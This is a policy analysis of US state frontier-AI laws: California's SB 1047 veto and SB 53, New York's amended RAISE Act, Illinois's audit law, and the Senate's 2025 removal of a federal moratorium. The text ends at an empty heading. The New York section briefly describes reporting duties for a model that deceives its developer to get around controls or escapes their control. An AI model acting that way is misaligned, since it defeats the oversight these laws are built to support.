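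*Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024) dates the last override of a bill to July 1979, when the legislature overrode Governor Jerry Brown twice in 11 days. One bill gave state employees a retroactive raise, and the other restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. In February 1980 legislators also restored one spending item that Brown had struck, which is why some accounts give 1980 as the date. Over the next four decades governors issued 8,710 vetoes and the legislature overrode none of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021).

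California legislators who disagree with a veto usually pass the bill again, often in a changed form. They were still doing so at the end of the 2026 session, when they sent Newsom bills on immigrant students, data centers and public employee pay that he had already vetoed once (La, 2026, *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk*).

### Virginia's veto of HB 2094

On March 24, 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094, a bill designed very differently from SB 1047. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or largely determine important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a place to live. Developers of these systems and businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses would also have had to assess a system's effects before relying on it. The bill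 did not consider a model's size, so it could have covered a small program that screened job applicants but not a frontier model that only drafted letters.

HB 2094 therefore came close to what Newsom had asked for in his veto message, a law that considered high-risk settings and critical decisions. Youngkin still found it too rigid. He argued in his own veto message that it could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, would burden startups without large legal departments the most, and would reduce jobs and investment in Virginia. Newsom had also written about adaptability and the danger of curtailing innovation, and each governor cited his own executive order on AI as evidence that his state was already acting.

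Newsom and Youngkin disagreed about whether new law was needed. Youngkin thought that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and other subjects covered many of the issues. Newsom wrote that California needed new safeguards and promised to work on them with the legislature. Wiener could hold him to that promise the following year, while HB 2094's supporters had no such promise from Youngkin.

Overriding Youngkin was also less plausible than overriding Newsom, whose own party had the seats to do it but chose not to try. Virginia requires a two-thirds vote of the members present in each house, and Democrats, who had carried the bill, held only 51 of 100 seats in the House of Delegates and 21 of 40 in the Senate. They would have needed many Republicans to vote against a Republican governor.

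## What governors signed after the veto: California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and both applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By July 2026 the governors of New York and Illinois had signed similar frontier model laws. Illinois was the third state to enact one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three laws are milder than SB 1047. The threat of a veto explains part of the difference, most visibly in New York, where the governor would sign only a rewritten bill. Legislators cut other provisions themselves before any governor had to decide.

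### What SB 53 took from the California report

The experts Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. According to CSIS, the report treated transparency as the key to better research on frontier AI safety. It also proposed third-party evaluations, in which independent experts test a model for vulnerabilities, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, adds that the report called for rules in line with leading safety practices.

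The Senate had already passed Wiener's new bill, 37 to 0, on May 28, according to PolicyRisk's voting record, *California SB 53*. That version did not require anyone to publish a safety framework. The Assembly added the main duties over the summer, and its September 5 amendments created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, according to the California Legislature's staff analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*.

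The Act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering details such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a safety framework each year and follow it. The framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company.

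The report clearly influenced much of this. Its emphasis on transparency became the duty to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and developers must explain how their frameworks draw on national and international standards. Its advice on whistleblowers became a ban on retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and a requirement for anonymous reporting channels.

Newsom's own experts supported independent testing, but the law does not require it. CSIS found that the early bill had no requirement to hire a third-party evaluator. Legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The law now requires developers only to disclose whether, and to what extent, they used outside evaluators. CSIS attributes such retreats to industry opposition, which is plausible, but the successive versions of the bill do not show who asked for this one.

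The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes a statement from the experts that the law "moves us towards" the principle of "trust but verify". Their careful wording is fair, because SB 53 relies mostly on what developers report about themselves.

In the same announcement, Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". A year earlier, he had complained that Newsom's office stayed silent until the veto. This cooperation may be the veto's most important effect on SB 53, because a legislator who has lost a bill to a governor's veto has a strong reason to involve him while the text can still change.

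Wiener left much of SB 1047 out of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the omissions as the ability to shut a model down completely, safety duties that applied before training, yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines based on the cost of computing. SB 53 also doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that publishes a poor framework and follows it has probably complied.

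The law contains close to half of what Anthropic asked for in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. It requires developers to write and publish their own frameworks and to be truthful about them, but it omits the shared liability for catastrophes that the company also proposed.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company in the "large" group. He can act before there is harm or an imminent threat, which the final SB 1047 mostly would not have allowed, but on narrower grounds and for much smaller penalties.

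SB 53, the milder bill, passed the Assembly 59 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047. No senator had opposed SB 53 in May, so support fell, as it had in 2024, once the bill contained real duties for developers.

### New York's chapter amendments

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on June 12, 2025. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. The bill was stricter than SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had until January 1, 2026 to decide whether to sign it.

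New York governors have an option that Newsom lacks, or at least doesn't use in this form. The accounting firm KPMG's guide *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains the practice, known as chapter amendments. Before signing, the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders. She then signs the bill as passed, and the leaders introduce a second bill that makes the agreed changes. Formally she can only sign or veto, as in California, but in practice she can offer to sign a bill she dislikes in return for a promise to replace it.

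Both sides can gain from a deal. The sponsors get a law, whereas a veto would send them back to the beginning, possibly for another year. The governor gets a law closer to her preferences and doesn't have to explain a veto to the bill's supporters. Her bargaining power comes from how much worse a veto would be for the sponsors than a deal, and it is greatest when legislators doubt that they could override her. The public sees little of the bargaining, which happens after the hearings and floor votes.

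Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, she complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to changes, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT. A bill with those changes followed in January, and she signed it on March 27, 2026.

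The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, though described as an amendment, repeals the entire article that the first bill had added to state law and replaces it with a new one. Only the name and general subject remain intact.

The arrangement carries a risk for the governor, because the first bill becomes law when she signs it, whether or not the legislature keeps its promise. The original RAISE Act was to take effect 90 days after signing, around March 19. The replacement, which moved the start to January 1, 2027, came eight days later, so by those dates the stricter law was in effect in New York, on paper, for about a week.

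### What changed in the RAISE Act

Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal of the RAISE Act's deployment ban perhaps the most significant change. The June 2025 text barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing serious crimes largely on its own. Developers also had to put safeguards in place against such harm and keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The 2026 version replaces these rules with duties to publish and report.

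The RAISE Act's maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, so the RAISE Act's original figures match SB 1047's caps for a $100 million model, the least expensive that bill would have covered.

The scope also changed. The June text covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. It also counted some cheaper models as frontier models if they were made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) and the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that performed well at a low reported cost. The 2026 text drops the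 distillation rule and uses California's tests instead: 10^26 operations for all frontier developers and $500 million in revenue for the large ones. A company with high spending and low revenue, such as a well-funded startup, could have faced every duty under the June text but now faces only the lighter ones.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which makes its law look stricter than California's, but it made the definition of an incident much narrower. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the 2026 text, theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a company's most dangerous model, and the company would have no duty under this definition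 to report it until someone was hurt. The authorities would learn of fewer incidents, and of some too late to help.

Developers must still report one kind of early warning, even if no one is injured. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Hochul's version is also stricter. It counts more than 50 deaths or injuries as a catastrophe, down from 100, and also covers the risk that a model will escape its developer's control. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. They cannot develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their main owners.

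The 2026 text also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write binding rules, including new reporting requirements, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Funded by large developers, the New York office resembles the Frontier Model Division that Wiener had dropped from SB 1047. The governor's rewrite added the office but removed the bill's ban on dangerous releases. The office's effect will depend on the rules it writes.

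NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York initially passed an audit requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. An early print of the bill from the New York State Senate did require a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections. But Hunton's detailed list of duties in the version that passed, a later print, includes neither. The legislature therefore seems to have removed both before June 12, in which case Hochul's veto power was at most an indirect cause.

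CSIS attributes the convergence on California's model to a "lock-in effect", in which SB 53's final text, once it became law, was a benchmark that other states could adopt with less controversy. Hochul had another reason to copy it, because a developer that already complied with California's law could hardly argue that New York's version was unworkable. The same few companies and advocacy groups also lobbied in both states. Either way, Newsom's 2024 veto probably influenced New York's law, since it had pushed Wiener toward the bill that Hochul then used as her model.

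### How Illinois kept its audits

Illinois was the first state to require frontier developers to pay outsiders to check their safety practices. State Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, proposed this requirement in February 2025 in HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). A year later, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which followed the California and New York laws more closely. Its official synopsis does not mention audits.

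Neither bill became law. Legislators took an existing bill, SB 315, and replaced everything after its opening words (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*). The final text combines Edly-Allen's title and structure with a yearly audit. The Senate passed it on May 21, 2026, after four floor amendments (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and the House passed it on May 27 (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*, NBC News).

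The audit clause in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely resembles the one in the early print of New York's bill. Both, for example, call for a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls and of how it empowers the senior staff responsible for them. Illinois added more safeguards. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that this happen on its premises and without notes.

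Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million if it does so again. The Act sets no fine for careless auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have fined auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

Three industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern center finds this argument weak because the audits start only in 2028 and the requirement itself will create demand for auditors. It also notes that the audit covers little, since an auditor checks only whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework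 is good enough or the model is safe.

That answers the industry's point about missing standards better than the long lead time does. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, even without an agreed test for dangerous models. But the audit is only useful if the promises are specific enough to check. The center quotes a line from one existing framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company had broken. Companies now have a reason to write vaguely, though publication creates some pressure to be specific, since rivals, reporters and legislators can compare the frameworks.

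### Why OpenAI backed SB 315

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in 2026 both it and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate. According to ClawdBytes' *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026), an unofficial news summary, OpenAI had earlier supported a bill that would have shielded developers from liability. OpenAI spokesman Chris Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and said the shield had never been the company's position.

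Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's support for the Illinois law in a Daily Herald opinion article, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. She praised the law's audits because the state would not have to take companies at their word. She also called the law "reverse federalism in action", meaning that states would build momentum for a federal law by adopting the same framework one by one. She ended by asking Congress and the White House to follow with a "harmonized federal framework".

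OpenAI's goal has therefore changed less than its tactics. In 2024 it wanted one national rule and opposed a state bill that differed from anything Congress was likely to pass. By 2026 Congress had still passed nothing, and three large states had nearly identical laws. Supporting those laws gave OpenAI something close to a national rule. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* similarly points out that a developer releasing its models nationwide will have to meet all three states' requirements.

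By then, compliance also required little new work. The New York legislature found in S. 8828 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. For a company that already publishes a framework, Illinois mainly adds an audit against that framework, which is easier to accept than rules written by a regulator.

A skeptic could read the endorsement as preparation for a weak federal law. Mild, uniform state rules would make it easier to ask Congress to enact the same rules and forbid anything stricter. SB 315 partly guards against this. Each of the three laws lets developers meet some state requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, but in Illinois the federal standard must also require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. A federal rule without audits would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place unless Congress expressly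 or implicitly overrode it. OpenAI's position on audits in a federal bill will be a better test of its motives than an article written in the week of the signing.

Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Illinois constitution lets governors return a bill with specific recommendations for change, a formal power that Hochul lacks and has to improvise. Pritzker did not use it, and he would have been in a weak position to do so because three-fifths of each house can override him. The House had passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly so, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Party loyalty might still have protected a veto, as it does in California, but he had little reason to try one with both leading developers in favor of the bill.

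SB 315 also stops Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and California's law has a similar clause. State legislators who object to federal limits on their own powers have thus limited the powers of local governments.

### The four bills compared

The table gives SB 1047 as it reached Newsom and the other three as they now stand.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
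|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; some fine-tuned models costing $10 million or more | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports in 72 hours | Framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection; incident reports in 15 days | Framework, transparency reports, ownership disclosure; incident reports in 72 hours | Framework, transparency reports, ownership disclosure, whistleblower protection; incident reports in 72 hours |
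| Third-party audit | Yearly | None; must disclose any use of outside evaluators | None; must disclose any use of outside evaluators | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Yes, for failure to take reasonable care | No new liability; existing law applies | No new liability; existing law applies | No new liability; existing law applies |
| Maximum fines | 10% of computing cost, then 30%; mostly after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
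| Regulator | Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models; attorney general enforces | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Effective date | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

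The three laws still differ, mainly on audits, whistleblowers and the deadline for incident reports, and these differences create some work for developers. They differ more from the vetoed SB 1047, the only one of the four bills that could have made a developer keep a model off the market or pay for failing to take reasonable care.

### Newsom's objection to size thresholds

Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it overlooked smaller, specialized models. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for its most demanding duties, so a small company is exempt from those duties even if its model is enormous and dangerous.

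SB 53 also addresses his concern about specialized models less well than SB 1047 did. It covers only "foundation models", which KPMG's guide defines as trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on biological data would probably fall outside that definition at any size. SB 1047 had no such test, so it could have covered a specialized model that was large and costly enough.

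Few models exceed the computing threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three notable models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) had used more than 10^26 operations, and that about fifteen had used between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are probably too low, because leading developers seldom disclose how much computing they use. KPMG expects the number of companies and models above the thresholds to grow quickly by 2030. That growth would bring in more large models, but not the small ones that Newsom had worried about.

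Legislators had other ways to cover smaller models. The EU sets its strictest tier at 10^25 operations and lets its AI Office add smaller models that it considers dangerous. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to tell the legislature if smaller developers might be creating substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose how to deal with them. CSIS thinks this could have eased the concerns in the veto message, but legislators dropped it. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions, and only the legislature can adopt the changes. New York's rule on distilled models would have covered some cheaper systems, but the rewrite Hochul negotiated removed it.

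Newsom could defend signing SB 53 by arguing that people expect less security from a law that requires disclosure than from one that forbids dangerous releases, so a gap in its coverage is less likely to create the "false sense of security" he had warned about. He had also asked for evidence, and by 2025 he had a report from his own experts. But this defense implies that he could accept the size threshold once the duties attached to it were light, which would mean his real disagreement with SB 1047 was about how much a large developer should have to do. In that case, he would have found it even harder to sign a bill that met his stated objection by covering more models but kept SB 1047's duties.

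Several things changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. Newsom's staff helped draft the second bill, and a year of progress in AI had made the risks easier to take seriously. Two decisions by one governor cannot show how much each change mattered, but they do show that a size threshold alone was not enough to make him veto a bill.

### Massachusetts, Michigan and enforcement

Two other states were considering similar bills in mid-2026. One of them, Massachusetts S. 2630, follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds, a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, and optional use of outside evaluators. The legislature had not passed it by June 2026, when the CSIS comparison ends.

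Michigan H.B. 4668 differs more. It would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for their models over the previous 12 months, and reach individual models that cost as little as $5 million. It would require third-party audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. In June, CSIS described the bill as far from final approval and thought legislators might soften or remove the audits, as happened in California. The two-year sessions in both states end around the turn of the year, and bills that have not passed by then must start again.

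Of the three laws, only SB 53 is in force, so until January 2027 California's attorney general is the only one with a frontier model statute to enforce. None of the three lets members of the public sue over a catastrophic risk. The states also keep incident reports out of public records, so outsiders will depend on the anonymized summaries that state agencies must publish each year. California's first summary is due from January 1, 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

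## How the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, before any governor had signed a frontier AI bill and while SB 53 was still in the California legislature, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate because it was moving through reconciliation, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

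### What the House passed

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the proposed moratorium late on a Sunday night, and the committee took it up that Tuesday, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The committee voted to advance it on Wednesday, GovTech reported. By comparison, SB 1047 took almost seven months to get through the California legislature.

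On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The bill also contained much of Trump's agenda on taxes and immigration, and the House did not vote separately on the moratorium, so members' votes are weak evidence of their views on AI regulation.

The version of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that the House passed would have barred states, cities and counties until 2035 from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. Automated decision systems included any process based on AI, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision, so credit scores would probably have qualified. The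 Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025) counted more than 20 California laws from the previous year that the state could no longer have enforced, and 30 pending bills under threat.

The House text made four exceptions. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits. They could apply general laws to AI if those laws treated it like other technology that does the same job, and they could charge reasonable fees. They could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. Republicans added this last exception shortly before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The text joined the first three exceptions with "and", so on a literal reading a general law escaped the ban only if its main purpose was also to help companies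 deploy AI.

None of these exceptions would have exempted a frontier model law. A duty to publish a safety framework applies only to AI developers, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both relied on civil fines. The moratorium also had no threshold for computing power or cost, so it applied equally to rules for the most capable models and rules for programs that sort job applications.

The moratorium would have restricted state AI laws without imposing any federal duties on developers in return. The same section would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, but for modernizing government computer systems. Limiting state law without setting a federal rule is unusual, and it gave states a plausible argument against the moratorium under the Supreme Court's rule that Congress may not simply forbid them to legislate in a field.

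### The Byrd rule

The Byrd rule limits what a Senate majority can put into a reconciliation bill. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, it bars provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to their policy purpose. Any senator can object to such a provision. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. The presiding officer normally follows the advice of the parliamentarian on these questions, a nonpartisan official who reviews the text before it reaches the floor.

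Budget objections could remove almost any part of the bill, including its title. Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), a log of the final session, records that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to the three lines containing the title and that the chair struck them out. Nearly ten hours earlier, a tax amendment for teachers had failed with 54 votes because it needed 60 to waive the budget rules.

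The House moratorium was easy to challenge under the Byrd rule, because forbidding states from enforcing a law costs the federal government nothing. Pairing the ban with $500 million for federal computer systems didn't help, because the states had no part in that spending.

### A condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, published a new version of the ten-year moratorium on June 5. States that did not comply with it could not receive money from BEAD, the $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to help states extend broadband to places without it. Cruz's text, reprinted in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the program and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband.

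The revision made the moratorium a condition on federal spending, which the Byrd rule allows. This "smoothed the path" to the parliamentarian's approval, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). It also made the moratorium easier to defend in court, because Congress can attach conditions to money that a state is free to refuse.

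The parliamentarian accepted Cruz's approach in a ruling announced on Saturday, June 21, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported. Sources told Axios (2025) that adding a $25 million earmark for contracts with suppliers of AI infrastructure had helped. The earmark let the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost, assign a small budget effect to individual parts of the section.

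### $500 million or $42 billion

Cruz's office insisted that the condition applied only to the new $500 million, and that a state could avoid it by not taking any of that money. Democrats insisted that it applied to the entire $42.45 billion. If divided equally among 50 states, the new money would have come to $10 million each and the original grants to about $850 million, though the real shares were unequal. The dispute mattered because many governors might give up the power to regulate AI to keep $850 million, but few would do so for $10 million.

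Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that the Democrats were largely right about the text. They noted that one subsection did apply only to money made available after the bill became law, but another changed BEAD's general rules on taking money back and let the Commerce Department withdraw any "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium. A state that accepted $10 million in new money and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could therefore lose its whole broadband grant. If a state refused the new money but the department withdrew its old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get that grant back.

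Senators told Axios on June 26 that the parliamentarian had reopened her review and asked for a rewrite (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025)). Her second ruling approved the provision as long as the conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz said "The issue is settled" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a release from his side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

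*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that the text still had the same defect on the afternoon of June 30, and it raised a second problem. The moratorium was worded as a plain prohibition, so a company could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, as airlines had done under a similar statute. The Byrd rule required the moratorium to be a necessary condition of the spending, and the paper argued that a right for outsiders to sue could not be such a condition. The parliamentarian does not seem to have ruled on this point.

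By then the two sides disagreed less than their public statements suggested. Cruz's office conceded that a state could lose its existing money if it took some of the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). They still disagreed about whether a state could refuse the new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it could not, because the Commerce Department had to approve every state's spending plan and could withhold approval until the state accepted. She was predicting how officials would behave, and the text did not make that outcome inevitable.

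The prediction was more believable because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported. An optional program could do that only if nearly every state joined, and Lutnick's department would run it.

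### The opposition outside the Senate

On June 27, 17 Republican governors asked the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the group. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill but said "one small portion" of it threatened the states' work to protect people from the misuse of AI. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the signers' states, which include Thune's South Dakota and Johnson's Louisiana. Republicans held 32 of the 17 states' 34 Senate seats.

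Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, as did legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported that more than 260 state lawmakers signed one letter to Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had worked at Google, told Pluribus News that a decade is "a lifetime in technology" (*GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*). The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, asked senators to leave AI regulation to the states, although the House had already passed the moratorium.

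The moratorium had fewer supporters than opponents, but they were powerful. Microsoft and Meta made it a top priority, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Business groups warned that a patchwork of state laws would burden startups most and help China.

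The moratorium didn't require Congress to write a national AI law, and it would have removed companies' main reason to want one, which is the threat of state laws. This weakened its supporters' best argument, that a pause would give Congress time to write one good national law. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that if the federal government does nothing and states can do nothing, Congress has in effect decided to put innovation ahead of everything else.

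### Counting to 51

An amendment to remove the moratorium needed a simple majority, and a tie would leave the moratorium in the bill. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the amendment, they would need four Republicans to reach 51.

Four Republican senators had already objected to the moratorium, and the Texas Tribune identified them as its most ardent Republican opponents: Josh Hawley (Missouri), Ron Johnson (Wisconsin), Rand Paul (Kentucky) and Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee). Paul told the paper he would support an amendment, and Hawley promised a separate bill if the amendment failed. A fifth Republican, John Cornyn of Texas, worried about how the moratorium would affect his state's new AI law, which Governor Greg Abbott had just signed.

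Other votes that night show how much the fourth Republican mattered. The Senate Press Gallery log lists Democratic amendments on aviation safety and on funding for the White House budget office. Each won three Republican votes and failed 50–50.

Reconciliation spared the moratorium the 60-vote threshold, but it also let opponents remove a single clause with 51 votes in an open amendment process. It made each Republican vote more important as well. The Senate eventually passed the whole bill 51 to 50, with three Republicans against and Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so one more defection would have defeated Trump's main legislation of the year. The bill then had to return to the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among those saying they would vote against it if the AI language survived (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls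 through*).

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, the most vocal of the four. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry, and its ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On Sunday, June 29, the two agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt certain state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights over their name, image, voice and likeness. Blackburn said she was pleased and dropped her plan to strike the provision, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025).

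The exemptions protected a law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out on Sunday night that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so courts might well find its burden disproportionate. The deal would then have failed to protect the law that Blackburn most wanted to save. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, disagreed, telling Reason that the new wording made protection more likely (*Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). Only litigation could have settled the question, and that uncertainty alone gave Blackburn a reason to hesitate.

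Advocacy groups spent Monday attacking the loophole. Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts offered an amendment to remove the whole section. Late that night Blackburn abandoned the deal, which she had supported for less than a day, and joined Cantwell on a similar amendment. She told the Senate that there were "problems with the language", and that states had passed laws on online privacy and deepfakes while Congress had repeatedly failed to (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

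Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. An easy win is doubtful, because even without her, opponents could count on up to 47 Democrats and three Republicans, one short of the 51 votes they needed. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the final amendment, and her vote would have made 51. But Collins might not have joined without Blackburn, and the compromise might have satisfied Hawley or Johnson. The moratorium probably came within a vote or two of surviving in its five-year form.

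### Why the vote was 99 to 1

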